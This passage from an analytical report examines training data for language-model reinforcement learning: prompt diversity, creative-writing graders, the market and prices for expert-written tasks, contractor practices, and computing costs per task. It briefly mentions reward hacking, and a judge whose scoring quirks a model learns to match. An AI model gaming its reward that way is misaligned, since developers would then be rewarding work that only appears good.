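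*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* proposes another way to generate text from a model, intended to keep producing new concepts after the output of other methods becomes repetitive. The more varied output must still be good enough to train on, and counting distinct ideas doesn't measure that.

### What near-identical prompts cost in training

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 story prompts that fall into 50 groups of 20. In one group, every prompt is about someone finding a letter from a dead relative, and only the names and the hiding place change. At 16 attempts per prompt, the whole set takes 16,000 attempts.

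If the model learns what the grader rewards in each group after five prompts, the other 750 prompts use up 12,000 attempts and teach it almost nothing. The full set then teaches little more than 50 prompts would, each attempted many times. With a pass-or-fail grader, the later attempts all pass and get a weight of zero. A judge that gives finer scores can harm the model, because standard GRPO turns even trivial differences in score into large weights, which train the model to match quirks in the judge's scoring.

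Groups are seldom equal in size. Schaeffer and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that express each idea. Fifty equal groups give an effective number of 50. If one theme accounts for 804 of the 1,000 prompts and the other 49 have four each, the effective number is only 3.5. This figure exaggerates the loss for training, since four prompts may be enough to teach a rare theme. But it does show how heavily the set is concentrated on one theme.

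Removing near-duplicates before training saves computing time but doesn't add themes. If a generator can produce only 50 themes, the filter leaves about 50 prompts no matter how many the generator writes. More themes have to come from a better generating method, seed material or people.

A model's attempts at a task can also be too similar. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once all the attempts are versions of the same solution, the reward only compares those versions and improvement stalls. Varied prompts, whether written by people or generated, won't help much if the model responds to each one with 16 versions of the same story.

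### What expert readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the quality of creative writing by people and by AI models. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programs in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style.

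The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, leaving out the passages the writers had been asked to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

The study reports odds ratios, in which values below 1 favor the human passages. These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were, so the table also gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The shares for models without extra training are calculated from the odds ratios.

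| Readers and question | Odds ratio, instructions only | AI chosen | Odds ratio, trained on the author's books | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Expert readers, match to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

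Expert readers preferred the trained models' writing, which is evidence against the claim that models can't write prose that experts admire. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for that many words, although the model's text would still need editing to become a book.

But the models improved because they learned from human work. They needed an author's complete books, since twenty excerpts and a description of the style were not enough. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts by describing each passage from the books, and a copy of GPT-4o learned to produce the passage from the description. None of the authors had written a task or a rubric, so the study is better evidence for licensing good books than for commissioning training tasks.

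The comparison also favored the trained models on style, because each was trained on everything its author had published, while the writers were given 20 excerpts. Imitating someone else in 450 words is a narrow test of creativity, and the study trained its models by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

### How far experts agree

General readers liked the prose of the untrained models that experts rejected, so a laboratory has to decide whose taste to reward. It also has to know whether the people it chooses agree with one another. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

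kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how often expert readers agreed on writing quality, and found a kappa of 0.41 for the untrained models' passages and 0.67 for the trained models'. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, two experts agreed on about 70% and 84% of the comparisons, respectively. General readers' kappas were 0.08 and 0.12, so their agreement was only slightly above chance. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a higher kappa of 0.71 among 36 people with writing expertise who judged model writing of all kinds.

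These figures limit how well any grader can appear to do. Suppose one of two passages is better and each expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 70% of the time, *q* is about 82%, so even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only that often.

### Model judges of fiction and poetry

General models do much worse than that. Developers train reward models, a more specialized kind of grader, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Three studies compare general models with reward models as graders of creative writing.

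*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes on stories people posted to a Reddit writing forum. *Beyond Correctness* (ByteDance and partners, 2025) used trained annotators' choices between model-written texts in eight genres, after filtering out differences in correctness and length. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 choices by professional screenwriters.

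| Study | Agreement of general model judges with people | Agreement of reward models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 73% for the best | 78% after training on similar stories |
| *Beyond Correctness* | 53.9% on average | 52.7% on average for the standard type, 81.8% for the best on English texts |
| Li and colleagues | 60% and 62% | 68.3% for the best |

Random guessing would score 50%. The low averages in *Beyond Correctness* suggest that many graders can detect errors but are poor at judging style. However, the average for standard reward models may be unreliable, because two very different models have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres, probably through a copying mistake. The best reward model, which reasons before it chooses, scored 92% on English poetry, apparently on only 25 pairs. The study kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed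 on the better text, which removed the most disputed cases.

Reasoning doesn't reliably explain that success. Fein and colleagues found that adding it lowered their reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Their grader also did less well on new stories, written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When online workers compared the stories it ranked highest and lowest for each prompt, they chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%, a small margin for the two ends of a ranking. The best general judge did no better than chance.

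Some qualities may be hard to put into a rubric. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a written concept. A second model had to work out the concept from the labels alone, and the researchers checked whether its version gave the same labels on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, models could convey some, such as "joke ends with surprise", but it seemed likely that even much larger models would still fail to convey others, such as "comic voice". Giving examples helped little.

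This supports the suppliers' point about tacit knowledge, and it may be one reason model-written rubrics did badly on RubricBench. But people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to convey. A laboratory could therefore train a grader on people's choices instead of their explanations, as with the learned bank of criteria that nearly matched human rubrics.

### Reinforcement learning on stories

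Li and colleagues at Alibaba built their grader this way and then used it to train a writing model. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning, which the researchers kept only if Gemini picked the screenwriters' choice in both orders of presentation. This left about 1,400 pairs, or at most 35%, compared with the 25% that random guessing would have left. The researchers trained the grader on these explanations, and then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several strong models agreed.

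A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the stories. It had already been trained on a large body of fiction and about 5,000 passages from published novels. Models had derived a plot outline and character descriptions from each passage, and these became the prompt. During GRPO, the grader scored each new story +1 or −1 by comparing it with one picked at random from the same group.

On 300 new prompts, human readers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the same model before that training in 72% of comparisons and the earlier version in 17.5%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the trained model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59% to 25%. A grader that agrees with screenwriters only 68% of the time can therefore still improve a model's writing.

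The grader's accuracy still mattered. When the researchers repeated the training with a standard reward model that agreed with screenwriters 54% of the time, readers preferred the version trained with the more accurate grader in 63% of comparisons. These tests measured quality, so they don't show whether the trained model's stories became more alike.

The reward can also come from an author's books. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes four models, each trained to write like one classic author. A small network scored how closely each story resembled the author's text, and content and completeness earned smaller rewards. The paper warns that the network may partly be matching words and subjects instead of style. Nobody had to write a rubric or compare stories, but a story can't earn a higher reward for being better than the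 author's work or different from it.

### Whether a reward needs agreement

In the Weights & Biases podcast, Edwin Chen argues that agreement between annotators is a flawed measure of quality for work such as poetry, and that meeting a checklist doesn't make a poem great. Readers agree most easily on what they can count, and good readers may disagree about a daring poem, so a supplier that discards every disputed verdict will tend to discard the daring poems. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a test of creativity in models, is a practical example, since it keeps only the fiction criteria on which experts reached a kappa of at least 0.4.

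One objection is that a reward is unstable when readers disagree. If readers are evenly split between two poems and a random reader judges each comparison, the updates push the model in opposite directions and cancel out, so the training costs money and teaches the model nothing.

But a reward can be stable even when readers agree little more often than chance. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the first of two poems. Two random readers then agree only 52% of the time, a kappa of 0.04, yet the majority of a panel of 25 will favor the first poem 85% of the time. A laboratory can get a usable reward from such readers if it pays for enough of them or trains a grader on enough of their choices.

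Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. A grader that scores one of two equally good answers higher will train a model to prefer that answer, which reduces variety.

Chen's objection is stronger if a laboratory trusts one excellent reader more than a panel. An editor with consistent preferences provides a stable reward even if no other editor shares them. But a model trained on that reward will learn to write for that editor, so a laboratory that also wants variety would need several graders with different tastes.

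## What laboratories buy, and what suppliers and staff report

Frontier laboratories seldom publish tests of the tasks they buy, but people who work for buyers and suppliers have described the trade. For their newsletter piece of early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed nine people by call and nine in writing. Four others only checked the findings. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at frontier laboratories, and at "neolabs", newer model developers such as Cursor. Barber and Denain don't say how they chose these people or how many were buyers. Many of the quotations come from founders who sell environments and have an interest in making demand look strong.

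Besides worrying about reward hacking, the interviewees agreed that it is hard to make more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said this difficulty kept the company from earning more. If they are right, quality control is scarcer than expert knowledge. Generated tasks would then face the same shortage, since someone or something has to check them too.

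Demand was moving toward office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. Interviewees expected longer tasks that use several applications. One thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said these tasks are easy to make but do less to improve other skills.

Suppliers often don't know what happens to their products after the sale. One start-up employee estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. But laboratories can also use an environment to collect attempts for a model to imitate. A founder said that laboratories trailing the leaders tend to prefer this, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

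### Prices and contracts

Several interviewees gave the same rough range for the price of a task. The other prices in the table come from fewer people, and the one for a simple copy of a website is from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | About $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
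| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

A researcher at a neolab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. That buys 150 to 250 tasks at $2,000 each, or 1,500 to 2,500 at $200 each. The suppliers' published experiments used between a few hundred and 2,000 tasks for training, so one such contract could pay for a similar number.

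The more tasks a copied website supports, the less it adds to the cost of each one. A $20,000 copy that supports 200 tasks adds $100 per task. A $300,000 copy of Slack would have to support 3,000 tasks to add the same amount.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That is about what a supplier would earn by selling the same tasks to four or five laboratories. A laboratory that buys without exclusivity saves most of the exclusive price, but its rivals can train on the same tasks.

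Generated tasks can be far cheaper than human-written ones. Agent World Model produced its tasks for roughly 6 cents each, and even the low end of the price range for human-written tasks is more than 3,000 times that. The generated tasks were simpler than the ones suppliers describe, and some were impossible to complete. Still, buyers who pay $2,000 for a task must either expect much more from it or lack a generator that can produce the kind they want.

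### Spending and revenue

The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This figure is also one of the least certain, because the plan was still under discussion and Anthropic may have spent more or less. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's environment budget would be about a twentieth of that, though the two figures are for different companies.

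Firmer figures are available for one supplier, Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, accounted for $559 million of this (about 91%). In June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, well above the half-year's monthly average of $102 million. Mercor expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) traces the revenue figures to fundraising material, which a company prepares to persuade investors.

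These totals overstate what laboratories spend on expert-written tasks, because Mercor also sells ratings of chatbot answers and tests of finished models. When Scale AI announced its line of environments, it said nearly half of its new data training projects involve reinforcement learning environments. The share of revenue could be much higher or lower, because projects differ in size. Scale AI also reported that open models improved on matching public tests after training in its environments, but it gave no scores in the announcement.

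Mercor's $750 million funding round in November 2026 included investments from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the software company Salesforce, according to Foody. Some of the money bought shares from employees, so not all of it was available for new work. Foody's announcement also emphasizes sales to ordinary companies that want to adapt open models to their own work. According to 茄子, Mercor expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and expects model developers to supply less than a third of the total by 2030. Investors who value Mercor at $20 billion are therefore betting on much more than laboratories' demand for training tasks.

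### Chinese customers

Chinese laboratories are buyers too. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and win more customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two other American suppliers, criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping these customers copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

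The critics compete with Mercor, so they have a commercial interest in objecting. But the trade is informative because it shows that a laboratory that knows how to generate tasks can still find some worth buying. Chinese laboratories have published some of the most detailed accounts of generated tasks, and one of them, Xiaomi, both generated tasks and bought them from vendors.

### How contractors write a task

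The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, according to Longreads, a site that recommends long articles. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature, a worker with the pseudonym Katya describes joining Mercor after AI had taken over much of the work in her field, content marketing. A program interviewed her by webcam. She agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, then joined a project that already had several hundred workers.

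Each person wrote a request that a user might make to a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria defining what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours. Other people then reviewed the work. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for.

Surge AI followed a similar procedure for ComplexConstraints but also tested each criterion on the model judge. Katya's account includes no such step, so tasks labeled "expert-written" can differ considerably in how much they were tested.

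Katya liked the work and the pay. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. Mercor soon offered her another job. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. This time she rated real conversations, many of them apparently between a chatbot and people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English.

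The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), that four platforms hired her for seven projects and dropped her from all of them between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

Rapid turnover probably makes the data worse. A contractor who leaves after two days has barely learned what reviewers want, and one who doesn't know a project's purpose can't judge which tasks would serve it. Katya's project was very different from the months of full-time specialist work that Besiroglu and colleagues called for, though both count as human data.

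Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Business Insider reported earlier that Mercor contractors faced a rate of $16 an hour in late 2025, although some had earned up to $60 on other projects. In September 2025, Foody had put Mercor's average pay at $95 an hour.

Most contractors seem to work part-time. *The work of helping AI destroy work*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star in August 2026, reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 a week each. If the average rate was still near $95 an hour, that would be roughly ten hours of work a week.

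### Buying access to real work

Laboratories make some purchases mainly to learn how companies operate. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody gives the example of Goldman Sachs. A bank has little reason to hand over the records that would let a model automate its business, so laboratories hire former employees who know its procedures.

According to a WIRED report on a company presentation, relayed in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, OpenAI asks contractors to describe tasks from other jobs and upload the actual documents, spreadsheets or code they produced, after removing confidential and personal information. For another OpenAI project, described in Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026), people from particular occupations wrote tasks that reflect their real work,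 in fields including animal husbandry, commercial flying and music composition.

These purchases are better evidence that people's knowledge of real work is useful than that people must write each task and rubric. A laboratory that buys 1,000 real spreadsheets, with notes on what each was for, can have a model write many tasks around them, and the invoice would look much the same as one for finished tasks.

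### Contractors who use models

Models generate some of the material that laboratories buy as human work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that employers had fired people for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". A contractor who had used AI provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

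Reviewers rely on their own judgment to catch contractors who submit machine-written work. Under the rules, they may not use AI-detection software, which is considered unreliable, and should look at the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. Warning signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and work that arrives too quickly. Reviewers must also keep their reasons to themselves, so that contractors don't learn what to hide. These checks probably catch careless users more often than careful ones, and the number of dismissals is a poor measure of how much machine-written work gets through.

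Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. Most of the work in Cox's report was rating ChatGPT's answers. Writing a prompt, an answer and a rubric takes hours, so a contractor has even more to gain by giving that work to a model than with rating.

Undisclosed AI use is worse for a laboratory than openly generated tasks. The laboratory pays expert rates for a model's work, and it can't adjust its checks because it doesn't know which tasks the model wrote.

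Undisclosed machine-written tasks also distort research. Suppose a model trained on human-written tasks would score 5 points higher than one trained on generated tasks. If a fifth of the supposedly human set is machine-written, and those tasks are no better than the openly generated ones, the difference shrinks to about 4 points. Experiments that don't check for this will tend to underestimate the value of human-written tasks, though they may still fairly measure what buyers get for their money.

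Human work can also be bad when the worker doesn't use a model. A fourth contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Picking the worst answers is more harmful because it pushes training in the wrong direction, rather than only weakening the signal.

### How much suppliers automate

Suppliers restrict how contractors use models but use models heavily themselves. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries. Those salaries exclude pay for contractors, who receive about two-thirds of revenue, according to 茄子. Foody gives no amounts and says the spending makes employees better at their jobs. The money could go to recruiting interviews, quality checks, office work or filling environments with files, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how much of a typical task a model writes.

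Mercor also bought software expertise in July 2026 when it acquired Deeptune, a start-up that Foody says spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive had already backed the start-up.

Mercor's financial forecasts are consistent with this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. At a 56% margin, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue, down from a maximum of about 67% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor attributes the rise it expects to its growing size and a different mix of business. Automation could raise the margin, but so could selling the same tasks to several customers,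 which wouldn't change who writes them.

### Moving the work in-house

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently been doing "substantially more in-housing", meaning that they build tasks with their own data teams. This avoids the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and in fields such as AI research they already employ the experts. On Mercor's figures, a laboratory that hired the same contractors directly could save up to a third of the price, minus the cost of recruiting and managing them. Laboratories also work with software companies, such as Benchling in biology and Stripe in payments. Barber and Denain think it likely that these companies often help create environments or tasks for their own products.

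None of this means that laboratories need fewer people. An in-house team may employ experts, run a generator, or do both, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A fall in a supplier's sales would also be hard to interpret. Meta, for instance, suspended its work with Mercor because of a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

The clearest signs of replacement are in simpler work. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a 2025 WIRED report on people who rated answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. Internal documents suggested that their ratings were training an automatic rater to take over the job. In the same period, according to Business Insider, Scale AI cut a team of contractors who did "generalist" work. In 2026, by contrast, Mercor's revenue from model developers grew quickly and recruiters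 offered high rates for lawyers. Laboratories thus seem to be replacing routine judgments, or paying less for them, while paying more for specialized ones. Foody would predict this pattern, but it also fits a slower version of the opposing view, in which generated data replaces specialized work later.

### What purchases can show

A purchase shows that a buyer expected the tasks to be worth their price, given the other options at the time. The buyer may have been wrong, and a model might have been able to produce the same tasks.

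Laboratories may buy tasks for speed alone. A founder told Barber and Denain that the appeal of the large data companies is that "they have the guys". A laboratory that wants 1,000 accounting tasks next month may not have time to build and test a generator, even if the generator would be cheaper over a year. Laboratories may also buy out of habit. Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing sold human-labeled data before environments, so many laboratories already had contracts and contacts with them.

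The amounts are also small for the buyers. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, more than most tasks cost. When most of the budget goes to computing, a laboratory may buy human-written tasks to reduce the risk of wasting that computing, even without strong evidence that the tasks are better. It may also buy them because its rivals do, or because a supplier's claims are hard to check before training.

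Published figures leave out most of what laboratories spend on generated tasks. If a laboratory buys 1,000 tasks, the payment counts toward a supplier's revenue, but if it generates 50,000 more on its own computers, the cost is included in a computing bill of billions and not reported separately. Mercor's revenue could therefore be the same whether its tasks made up most of a customer's training set or a small part of it.

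Repeat orders would be better evidence, because a laboratory that has trained on one batch can measure the result before paying for another. Mercor's growth suggests that some customers order again. But its reported revenue combines repeat orders with first purchases, and tasks with ratings, so it doesn't show which products laboratories bought again.

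## Consequences for frontier laboratories

### What it costs to use a task

A laboratory spends money on a task when it buys or generates it, and again on computing time whenever a model trains on it. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a difficult task and concluded that paying thousands of dollars for such a task would soon be justified. Attempts at the hardest training tasks already used about 100,000 tokens, and that number was growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the price of output from Grok 4, a leading model at the time, because a company could sell the same computing time to customers instead. They assumed 64 attempts per task in each run, based on the group size used to train DeepSeek-R1, and that a laboratory would use each task in five runs.

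- One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
- One training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480
- Five runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400

Suppose a laboratory can buy a crude task for $100 or a careful one for $2,000, and then spends $2,400 on computing for either. The careful task costs 20 times as much to buy, but only about 1.8 times as much in total ($4,400 against $2,500), so it is better value if it teaches the model at least 1.8 times as much. This threshold would barely change if the crude task were free.

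Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that one run on a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000, with 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. When a reader asked about the difference, he replied that list prices for computing can easily be three times what companies pay, and that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks. He agreed that spending per task would rise, but thought Mechanize's forecast for the average environment was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

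At a third of the list price, an attempt costs $2.50, a run $160 and five runs $800. The right price to use depends on how scarce computing is. If a laboratory is turning customers away, training costs it the revenue from those customers, so the list price is a fair guide. If it has chips to spare, the lower price is closer to the true cost.

Both estimates cover only the tokens the model produces. In Xiaomi's run, producing the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the computing cost, and updating the model and grading the attempts accounted for the rest. Adding these other costs in the same proportion would raise the $800 figure to about $1,800, which would cancel much of Greenblatt's correction.

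The number and length of attempts affect the cost more than the price per token does. The last row of this table assumes 16 attempts of 130,000 tokens each, about what Xiaomi used. All three rows exclude the cost of updating the model and grading the attempts.

| Assumptions | Computing per task | Total with a $100 task | Total with a $2,000 task | How much more the $2,000 task must teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
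| Mechanize's figures | $2,400 | $2,500 | $4,400 | 1.8 times |
| A third of the token price | $800 | $900 | $2,800 | 3.1 times |
| A third of the price, with attempts like Xiaomi's | $52 | $152 | $2,052 | 13.5 times |

Mechanize's argument is therefore strong for tasks that need large groups of very long attempts, but weak for shorter tasks. A laboratory could reasonably pay thousands of dollars for a task that takes a model a day, while generating ten-minute tasks for cents each.

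Erdil and colleagues also predicted that spending per task on data and on computing would rise in proportion, because spending too little on one wastes money spent on the other. The two amounts could still be far from equal. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on computing for reinforcement learning. He argued that laboratories can buy more computing through an established industry, while good environment-building is hard to expand quickly.

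### How the price forecast turned out

Mechanize forecast that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, with rare ones at around $20,000. Most tasks cost less than the forecast, but the most expensive already cost more. Greenblatt's tenfold reduction of the forecast would give a few hundred dollars, near the bottom of the reported range, so his correction seems too large for bought tasks.

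Prices from late 2026 are harder to find. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about China's data trade, quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a real user's behavior. A record of complex work across several tools can cost around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). A laboratory that buys such a record may still have to turn it into a task and write a grader for that task.

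The average price per task depends heavily on whether it includes generated tasks. A laboratory that buys 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each and generates 50,000 at 6 cents each pays an average of $39 per task. Greenblatt found it more plausible that companies would pay Mechanize's prices for some high-quality environments than for the typical one, and the evidence so far fits that view.

Mechanize also expected laboratories to shift from generated tasks and low-paid contractors toward full-time specialists. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI, an American supplier, employs about 800 experts full time, which fits the forecast. But Mercor still relies on tens of thousands of contractors, and Xiaomi and DeepSeek have reported using generated tasks extensively.

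A high price doesn't guarantee careful work. In one case that Huxiu describes, contractors passed a 5-million-yuan order down a chain of subcontractors until the people at the end received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully labeled and the other 95% was padding. A buyer who checked only the first few files would have missed the padding, while one who checked five items at random would have had only about a 1 in 3 million chance of missing it.

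Chinese laboratories have started to test suppliers by ablation, which means training a model with and without a supplier's data and comparing the results. They permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. One comparison isn't enough, however. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a supplier whose tasks add 2 points could easily look useless. Averaging eight comparisons reduces the standard deviation to 0.75 points but requires 16 training runs.

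### Whether better environments would speed up AI progress

If good environments are the bottleneck, as Mechanize's founders argue, then a laboratory that got enough of them might improve its models much faster. Greenblatt argued against this expectation in a 2025 essay. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, laboratories need still better environments just to keep the same pace.

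His reasoning applies to technical progress generally. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, most of which seem enormous to the people working on them. He counted perhaps two advances in AI over the past 20 years or so that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at a large scale and possibly the scaling of generative pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

Greenblatt gave a similar answer to people who thought laboratories had only just begun to take environments seriously. The engineers who now build environments would otherwise have done other useful work. If an engineer contributes 12 units of progress by building environments and 10 by doing other research, moving a tenth of the staff to environments raises total progress by only 2%. The gain would be large only if laboratories had badly neglected environments, and he saw little public evidence of that.

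Data from Epoch AI only partly supports him. The best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the turn to reinforcement learning, so a new way of training can evidently speed up progress. But the data can't separate the effect of better environments from that of more computing or better algorithms, and it doesn't show that improving the environments again would cause another acceleration.

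Philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect slower gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimated that late in pretraining a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. A pass-or-fail score gives it at most one bit per attempt, so a million-token attempt provides at most about a three-millionth as much information per token.

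Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has clearly worked, but he suspects that it makes models very good at what they practice without improving them across the board the way pretraining did. DeepMind once hoped that training a system on one Atari game would help it learn others, but found that the training usually made the others harder to learn.

If Ord is right, laboratories will need separate tasks for every kind of work they care about, and demand for human expertise will keep spreading to new fields. Surge AI's experiments suggest the problem is less severe, since training on office tasks also improved a model's programming. But office tasks are less likely to teach a model something it had never learned.

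### Models that learn on the job

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) suggests in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories may be buying tasks they will soon not need. He argues that people don't practise with every piece of software before starting a job. In his view, if models soon learn at work as people do, prepared tasks will be pointless, and if they don't, human-level AI is not close.

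Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that the biologist does a hundred such tasks a day, many of them particular to one laboratory and its way of preparing slides, and that nobody will pay for a training set for each one.

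Patel considers the objection that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and command lines, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. His concession weakens his either-or argument, because even if models could learn on the job, a laboratory would still save money by teaching them common skills first, just as employers like to hire people who already know how to use a spreadsheet.

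A reader of the essay suggested that a group of models could learn quickly even if each one learns slowly. Thousands of copies would work for customers and identify tasks they do badly. The group would then build environments for those skills, train in them and update every copy. It might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it. The reader excluded skills that don't allow that much practice, such as winning a war.

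In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be checkable and that a model must also be able to attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point, a property he calls "grindability". A program can easily check whether an agent bought the right item on Amazon, but Amazon will block a thousand agents attempting the same purchase. He thinks this is one reason models learned to use computers more slowly than they learned to code. Copies of websites solve the problem, but nobody can copy a court case or an election in the same way. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of websites themselves.

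He also points out that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing serves customers, and that almost none of this work improves the model. Yet a model would learn from this work what organizations need and what mistakes it makes there. He describes one method for using this experience, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model's context contains the whole history of the job. The method trains a copy without that history to make the same predictions as the model that has it. This needs no grader, and the copy gets feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. But the method can only pass on what the model learned correctly during the session.

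More speculatively, Patel suggests that a model could build a simulation of one user's work and practice in it. This practice would still use tasks and environments, but the model would make them for a single customer, and a supplier could hardly compete at that scale.

Patel's later essay gives prepared tasks a larger role than his earlier one did. He now says they make an agent competent enough to do real work, after which it can learn from the work itself. He imagines that by the end of 2027 models could improve mainly by learning on the job. A laboratory that agrees should be careful about signing long contracts for tasks in ordinary office software, because its agents might soon get that practice at work. It would still need tests to find out what each update had changed.

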